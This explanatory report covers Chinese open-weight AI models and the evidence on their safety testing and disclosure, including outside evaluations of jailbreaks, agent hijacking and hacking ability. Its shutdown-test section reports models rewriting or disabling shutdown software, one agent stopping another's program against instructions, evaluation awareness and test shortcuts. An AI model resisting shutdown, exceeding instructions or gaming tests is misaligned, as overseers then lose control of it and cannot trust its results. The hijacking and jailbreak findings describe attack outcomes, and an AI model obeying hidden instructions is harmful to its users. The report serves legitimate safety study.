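# Chinese open-weight AI models and the debate over safety testing and disclosure

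## What did the Chinese developers release, and what did they disclose about safety?

Chinese open-weight AI models are large language models that companies in China publish for anyone to download, run and modify. A large language model generates text using patterns learned from vast amounts of writing. It stores those patterns in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Since December 2024, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, the technology group Alibaba and other Chinese developers have released the weights of models close to the strongest in the world, often with little or no published safety testing.

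People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about the releases. Critics say that careless publication makes dangerous tools available and pressures more cautious laboratories abroad to cut corners. Defenders say that the same releases give researchers, small companies and poorer countries access to a technology that a few American firms would otherwise control. Much of the argument depends on what the developers released and what they told the public about it.

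### Open weights, closed models and their protections

The developer of an open-weight model releases the model's weights to users. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), notes that many people reserve the term "open source" for projects that also share their training data and code, which few developers do.

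Developers protect models against misuse in two ways. Built-in safeguards are a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They come with the download because they are part of the model's weights, the same numbers that produce every other answer. Guardrails are separate filters and monitors that a provider runs on its own machines around a hosted model, so the download doesn't include them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on its best-known model, describes the guardrails on the company's own service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to judge them against eleven safety standards on subjects such as illegal activity, privacy and medical advice. The verdict determines whether the system withdraws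 the answer. The R1 download includes neither the keyword list nor the reviewing model. DeepSeek printed the review instructions in the paper and advised businesses to build something similar, but the licence does not require them to.

Built-in safeguards are also unreliable once a model's weights are public. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can change how a model behaves, including whether it refuses requests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections.

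A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user at once by changing the copy on its servers, or switch the model off in an emergency. It can do neither with open weights that other people have downloaded. It can publish a repaired version and ask everyone to switch, but the old files still work and nobody knows where they all are. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source of data records how open models spread, because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful hardware. Modified copies are even harder to repair, because a fix to the original does not reach them unless the author of each copy repeats the work. In September 2025, models derived from Chinese originals made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

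### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024 under licences that varied by version. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the licence for the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions limited them to research. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024 under a licence that restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it cheaper to run.

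In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. It solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the closed model DeepSeek was trying to match. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, modification or resale. It also released R1-Zero, a more experimental version, and six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output.

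Alibaba moved to similarly liberal terms in April 2025, when it released eight Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. By December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from unnamed models. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report the figure, add that such rankings can be gamed.

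Chinese developers released open-weight models in quick succession in 2026. White, in *Eight Days in China*, counted five major open releases around a single visit in April. They included the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, on 20 April and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B two days later. DeepSeek released V4 Pro the same month and a further version in August. A smaller related model, V4.1-Flash, was out by 13 September, according to Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, released its GLM-5 series.

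Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Taken at face value, its benchmark results put it level with the American frontier, though scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* disputes that reading. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* treats K3 as a sign that China was getting close to an equivalent of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. A missing safety report mattered less when Chinese models were well behind American ones.

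### Safety in the technical papers

Developers usually publish a technical paper with a major model. The papers of early 2025 give detailed accounts of design, training and test scores, but much less detail on safety. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an annotation system that attached several labels, including safety, educational value and subject, to over 30 trillion tokens of training text so that the team could filter and mix the data.

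The same report groups some of its tests under the heading "alignment", which in AI safety usually means making a system act as people intend, without doing harm. These tests measure how exactly Qwen3 follows instructions, how well its answers suit human preferences and how well it writes. None of them checks whether it refuses a dangerous request. The Qwen Team describes similar aims for the last stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to make the model better at following instructions, keeping to a format, pleasing the user, using tools and doing specialised work such as answering from retrieved documents.

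DeepSeek's original R1 paper, released in January 2025, has no section on safety, though it mentions a training stage for "aligning with human preferences". The expanded, peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes an ethics statement and a long safety report with figures for both V3 and R1.

For the central tests in that report, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from terrorism to academic cheating, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the answers as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and on a sample these labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. The company then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. DeepSeek tested its own models with and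 without guardrails.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no guardrails | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with guardrails | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no guardrails | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with guardrails | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
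| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

In practice, the two R1 rows describe different products. The version on DeepSeek's website gave an unsafe answer to 4.3% of jailbreak attempts, largely because it refused nearly everything. The downloaded weights, run as released, gave an unsafe answer to 85.9%. The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies run, so they compare most fairly with the rows that have guardrails, but they still show the protection people give up by running the downloaded weights.

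Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness of open models under jailbreaks to the lack of guardrails in local copies, but that can only be part of the explanation. V3 without guardrails gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the same attempts, less than half R1's rate, and the two models share a base. The likely cause of the difference is the training that turned that base into a reasoning model, though no test in the paper isolates its effect.

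The paper rates R1's inherent safety as "moderate", about equal to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where the rates were 25.2% for R1 and 22.0% for GPT-4o, but not for jailbreaks. On six public benchmarks, R1 with guardrails averaged 95.0 out of 100, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6. But the paper gives a separate score without guardrails for only one of them, HarmBench, where R1 fell from 89.3 to 35.0. Many of those failures were fairly mild, such as reproducing copyrighted song lyrics.

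DeepSeek's safety tables cover V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero or the six smaller models, which the company had released just as freely. Most of the public benchmark scores come from an independent leaderboard as it stood in April 2025, three months after R1's weights went online.

OpenAI released a safety document, called a system card, when it launched o1 in December 2024. The system card reported refusal and jailbreak tests much like DeepSeek's, along with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how far a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also included findings from outside testers, including Apollo Research, which looked for signs that o1 would scheme against its developers. R1's safety report, even in its expanded form, has no dangerous-capability evaluation. It warns that stronger reasoning can make a harmful plan, such as one for making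 explosives, more workable, but it does not measure by how much. Refusal rates cannot show this, especially since users can train R1 to stop refusing.

### How often developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to find out how common such disclosure is. For *Beijing will not pace the frontier* (October 2026), it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a model as having such disclosure only if it could match a published safety-evaluation result to that specific model.

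China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 releases (3.6%) had a safety test result matching the model at any time, including nine (1.1%) that had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that matched the model.

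By this rule, R1 could count among the 31 but not among the nine, since its detailed results came out eight months after its weights. The difference between the two counts is more serious for open-weight models than for closed ones, because if a late result is bad, a developer can still restrict access to a closed model but not to weights that people have already downloaded.

By company, the count is 7 of 238 releases (2.9%) for Alibaba and 20 of 317 (6.3%) for the five start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, which leaves 4 of 302 for ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu combined. SemiAnalysis cautions that developers count variants differently, which could distort the comparison considerably. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that Alibaba tends to publish whole families of models in many sizes, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai put most of their effort into a single flagship. If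 Alibaba had published a thorough safety report on only the largest Qwen3 model, it might have scored one out of eight. Counting families instead of variants would probably raise the overall 3.6%, but it seems unlikely to show that disclosure at launch was a regular practice, since there were only nine such disclosures in nearly six years.

The count covers only what the companies published, not what they tested in private, a limit that China Economic Review also notes. The companies surely did some private testing. DeepSeek describes its 1,120 questions as an internal set for monitoring the safety of its models, and a company can use such a set for months before outsiders hear of it. The count also stops on 15 September 2026, so it excludes the risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December.

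## What have outside testers found?

The developers published few safety results, so most public evidence comes from outsiders, who usually test a model after its release. The US government made an early comparison.

### The American comparison of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

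In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, but the gap in security was much wider than the gap in ability. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

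CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, such as sorting a user's email. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

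DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates are fairly low. In one dataset, Ticong gives 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. Language also made a large difference in NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), which used an expanded set of questions. Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These scores measure political slant and accuracy, so they give little indication of whether a model would help with an attack.

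Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the comparison a political hit piece and objects that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did frame the results politically, announcing them with the words "American AI dominates". But Hartford has a stake in the argument as a developer of "uncensored" models, and CAISI did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss. MeriTalk reports that CAISI called the results preliminary and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

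Hartford's objection to the choice of comparison is stronger. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, without the guardrails of DeepSeek's own service. It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. Guardrails helped R1 considerably in DeepSeek's own tests, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from filters rather than the models. The 94% is still a fair estimate for someone who downloads R1-0528, though not for a visitor to DeepSeek's website.

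### Capability

Results like CAISI's cover three things. Capability is what a model can do without restrictions, such as finding a flaw in a program. Willingness to help is how often it complies with undisguised harmful requests. Resistance to attack is how well its refusals, or its adherence to the user's instructions, hold up when someone tries to break them. A weak model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than a capable one that refuses most harmful requests.

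CAISI's follow-up of May 2026 covered only capability and cost, with no jailbreak or hijacking tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, CAISI assumed that a model's chance of solving a task is a logistic function of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single score. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times better.

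DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI had fixed its list before it saw any results, and the list included tests that were not public. The pattern appears again in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model and gives these success rates:

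| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, public) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing code, public) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (translating software between languages, private) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
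| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 39.3% | 32% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on mathematics and science questions, where every model scores close to the maximum, but they score far lower on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. Keeping test questions secret, which Hartford criticizes, prevents developers from training models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking CAISI's scores.

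In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

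The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3's success shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to large ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

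For the K3 comparison, the institutes switched off the guardrails on the closed American models. That is the right way to compare ability, but it makes the American models look more available to attackers than they are. The public cannot switch off those guardrails, while anyone who downloads K3 gets all the ability the test measured.

### Willingness to help and resistance to attack

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is more informative than its 2025 comparison because it reports capability, refusals and resistance to hijacking separately. In the refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI ran the American models with the guardrails the public would encounter, but ran the Chinese models with only their built-in safeguards, as they would run on a user's own machine.

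Whether GLM-5.2 helped with hacking depended heavily on how the request was worded. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a harmful purpose. Attackers have no reason to state such a purpose, so the ten tasks are probably the better guide to how GLM-5.2 would respond to them. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. That test scored compliance and detail, but not accuracy.

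Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Less than a year earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's agents easy to hijack. GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese developer can release an open-weight model with decent protection against hijacking, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek, a different company, has improved.

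SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Wording probably explains the contrast with CAISI's 30 requests again, if SaferAI's tasks resembled ExploitBench more than a confession of criminal intent. A model that refuses every hacking task, as Opus 4.7 nearly did, is also no use to the people who defend networks.

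*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, found that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro were brittle under deliberate attack in several high-risk areas.

All of these results are lower bounds for open-weight models. NIST describes its own figures this way because it tried to bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards only through the wording of prompts. If someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, only the capability results still apply.

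### Concordia's risk index

In November 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, launched a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control. In each area a model gets a capability score, based on benchmarks of potentially dangerous knowledge and skill, and a safety score, based on tests such as refusing harmful questions, withstanding jailbreaks and answering honestly. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, in which a model ranks as riskier if it is more capable or less safe.

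Over the platform's first year of data, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. By contrast, the indices for DeepSeek and Qwen jumped early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Models in general became more capable over the same period, so the fall probably reflects better safety scores, though the index alone cannot prove it.

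Concordia found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in capability and safety, except that a small group of closed models had the highest capability and open models did notably worse in biology. Only weeks before, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Much of the difference between these findings arises because CAISI compared DeepSeek only with OpenAI and Anthropic. In Concordia's data, those companies' GPT and Claude families were the only ones that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 jailbreak methods. More recently, The Next Web reports, FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap CAISI found seems to reflect two American companies' unusual success at resisting jailbreaks, rather than simply a difference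 between China and the United States or between open and closed models.

The index is less suited to open-weight models because it lets a good safety score offset a high capability score. People who modify an open-weight model may remove its safeguards without reducing its capability. An open model and a closed model with the same index may therefore carry quite different risks.

### The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

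A year later, Concordia AI examined a single model in more depth. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia tested the four areas on its platform plus harmful manipulation, and ran tests with and without additional guardrails. It had earlier written a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the laboratory applied that framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

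V4 Pro was less capable than the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas of dangerous capability. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help untrained people with some tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It refused to persuade people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

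Concordia judged the August version substantially safer overall than the April one, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers used jailbreaks that they adapted to the model's responses. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If both ranges start from the same scores, guardrails recovered less than half of the lost points in the area where they helped least. A company that hosts V4 Pro and adds good filters would therefore reduce its vulnerability to jailbreaks but not eliminate it.

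### Shutdown tests and evaluation awareness

In Concordia's assessment of loss-of-control risks, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia otherwise found that the model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, had published a similar figure for a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. It ran 34 evaluations of the model's behavior as an agent. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a longer task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although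 its instructions said not to interfere.

Fangcun and Concordia tested different models under different conditions, so their similar figures of 39% and 40% do not confirm each other. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface, with whatever filters DeepSeek runs there, while Concordia's 40% comes from tests without guardrails. Fangcun's tests also suggest a likely explanation for the resistance. A model with a settled tendency to resist shutdown would presumably not stop after one sentence of instruction. The drop to 2% fits better with a model that resists because shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, which is also how Fangcun's researchers interpret it. That fault is easier to manage, provided that whoever sets up the agent includes the instruction, although the memory incident shows that an instruction does not always work.

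Both groups also noticed evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. Fangcun said V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise this. Concordia saw evaluation awareness frequently on well-known benchmarks, including the one for shutdown resistance, and advised caution about the results.

Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual because it has learned what testers reward, in which case the true rate of shutdown resistance is higher than 40%. It may also behave worse, if it recognises a contrived scenario and plays out the usual ending. Neither set of results shows which happened. The difference between Fangcun's 39% and 2% is probably more reliable than either number alone, because the model had a similar chance of recognising the test in both conditions.

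Capability results are less affected by whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that completes an attack on a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it recognised the simulation. However, a model might look weaker than it is if it refuses a task or underperforms on purpose. Concordia checked its logs for refusals on capability tasks and also looked for shortcuts. It found that V4 Pro had some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though few of these attempts amounted to an actual shortcut.

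### Who paid for the tests

DeepSeek paid Concordia for its assessment. They agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Those terms remove the most direct ways for a client to influence a report, and the 40% figure is unlikely to be one a client would want. Some weaker pressures remain, since a consultancy may hope for more work and the client decides which model to submit and when. Concordia's report came out on 26 November 2026, about three months after the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release the weights. Testing before release is more useful, and Tencent did this with its Hy4 model in November, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

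Fangcun took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek for its test of V4.1 Flash. It does work with other developers, and was one of the two firms that tested Hy4. Without private access, Fangcun used the same interface as any customer, so it could not test how results changed when DeepSeek's filters were turned off.

CAISI has no financial tie to DeepSeek, but it answers to a government that wants American models to win, and its 2025 announcement reflected that. Its later reports include results that favor Chinese models. In 2025 it found that an American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. CAISI and Concordia have opposite reasons to shade their findings, so their points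 of agreement deserve the most confidence. Both found V4 Pro less capable than the best closed American models. Both also found that DeepSeek's built-in safeguards fail under jailbreaks, CAISI in R1-0528 and Concordia in V4 Pro.

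## Do the releases weaken Western safety practices, widen access, or both?

In outside tests, the Chinese models trailed the best closed ones and had weak built-in safeguards. Critics also worry about the effect on Western laboratories, arguing that a closed model's refusals matter less once an open model will do the same tasks, that each open release makes the next look harmless by comparison, and that close competition puts any company that stops to test at a disadvantage. Defenders value the access the same releases give people outside a few large firms.

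### Refusals and the lag behind closed models

A closed model's refusal stops an attacker only until a comparable model will help, so its value depends on how long open models take to catch up. AISI measured that lag for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

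Open models lagged further behind on complete attacks. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long task, even if it has the hacking skill. An open model that handles single steps well may already replace a closed one for a skilled attacker, but a novice who needs the model to run the whole attack gains much less.

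The open models were cheaper in AISI's comparisons. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI used advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones. Still, a user could run V4 Pro more than forty times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt, which may make up for some lack of ability.

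Later estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined index of hacking tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models more generally. The methods differ, so these figures do not establish that the gap has widened. But AISI had warned that its own figure could not predict how soon open models would match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

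Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish by itself. If open-weight models lag by four to nine months, they should gain that ability between August 2026 and January 2027. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights later that month. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it is also strong at building complete exploits autonomously. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments support their finding. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of Mozilla's Firefox browser, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to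 users. The model could do this with $1,000 worth of computing.

So the ability has arrived at the early end of the range, but probably not at full strength. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. On the exploit-building tasks of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Barry's estimate would place GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

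Defenders used the interval to fix security bugs. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A few months' delay can therefore help defenders a good deal, although Epoch AI's experiment shows that the fixes can also help attackers until users install them.

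### Marginal risk and the next release

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If criminals can already download a capable model, withholding a similar one hardly hinders them and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies this reasoning to national policy in an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

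Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at potentially dangerous biology, as a hostile user might. It then compared these versions with its closed model o3 and with existing open models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The specially trained versions performed worse than o3 and stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched them without special training. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models could do.

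Chinese releases thus helped to justify an American one, but OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against a fixed threshold. Without such a threshold, a developer could defend a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, and never ask whether the total risk was acceptable. The least cautious developer would in effect set the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, raised the baseline for open models without any published dangerous-capability evaluation.

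Comparing abilities also leaves out price. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A release that adds no new ability can still add risk if it makes an existing ability much cheaper.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks and which safeguards it requires, contains a related provision. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people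 or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

Two of these conditions are weak when the rival's model is open-weight. Almost any safeguards on a hosted model are more protective than safeguards that users can remove. Once a dangerous model is freely available, OpenAI can also more easily argue that relaxing its own rules adds little to the total risk. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is stronger, since outsiders could then object. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document, confirms that the company still uses and revises the Preparedness Framework.

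### Competition and caution

Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that if Chinese laboratories catch up or nearly catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent tests. It adds that governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

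This argument is mainly about how close the competitors are, and it would apply to a closed Chinese model too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this point in a July company statement, arguing that whether authoritarian governments publish their models' weights is irrelevant to the contest with them. However, open release adds commercial pressure because it lets other companies host the same model and compete on price.

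In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. It gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

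Competition with China can also serve as an argument against slowing down at all. Leavy (2026) made that argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the same month as Amodei's first essay. The competition was therefore already discouraging caution in public debate, whatever its effect inside the laboratories.

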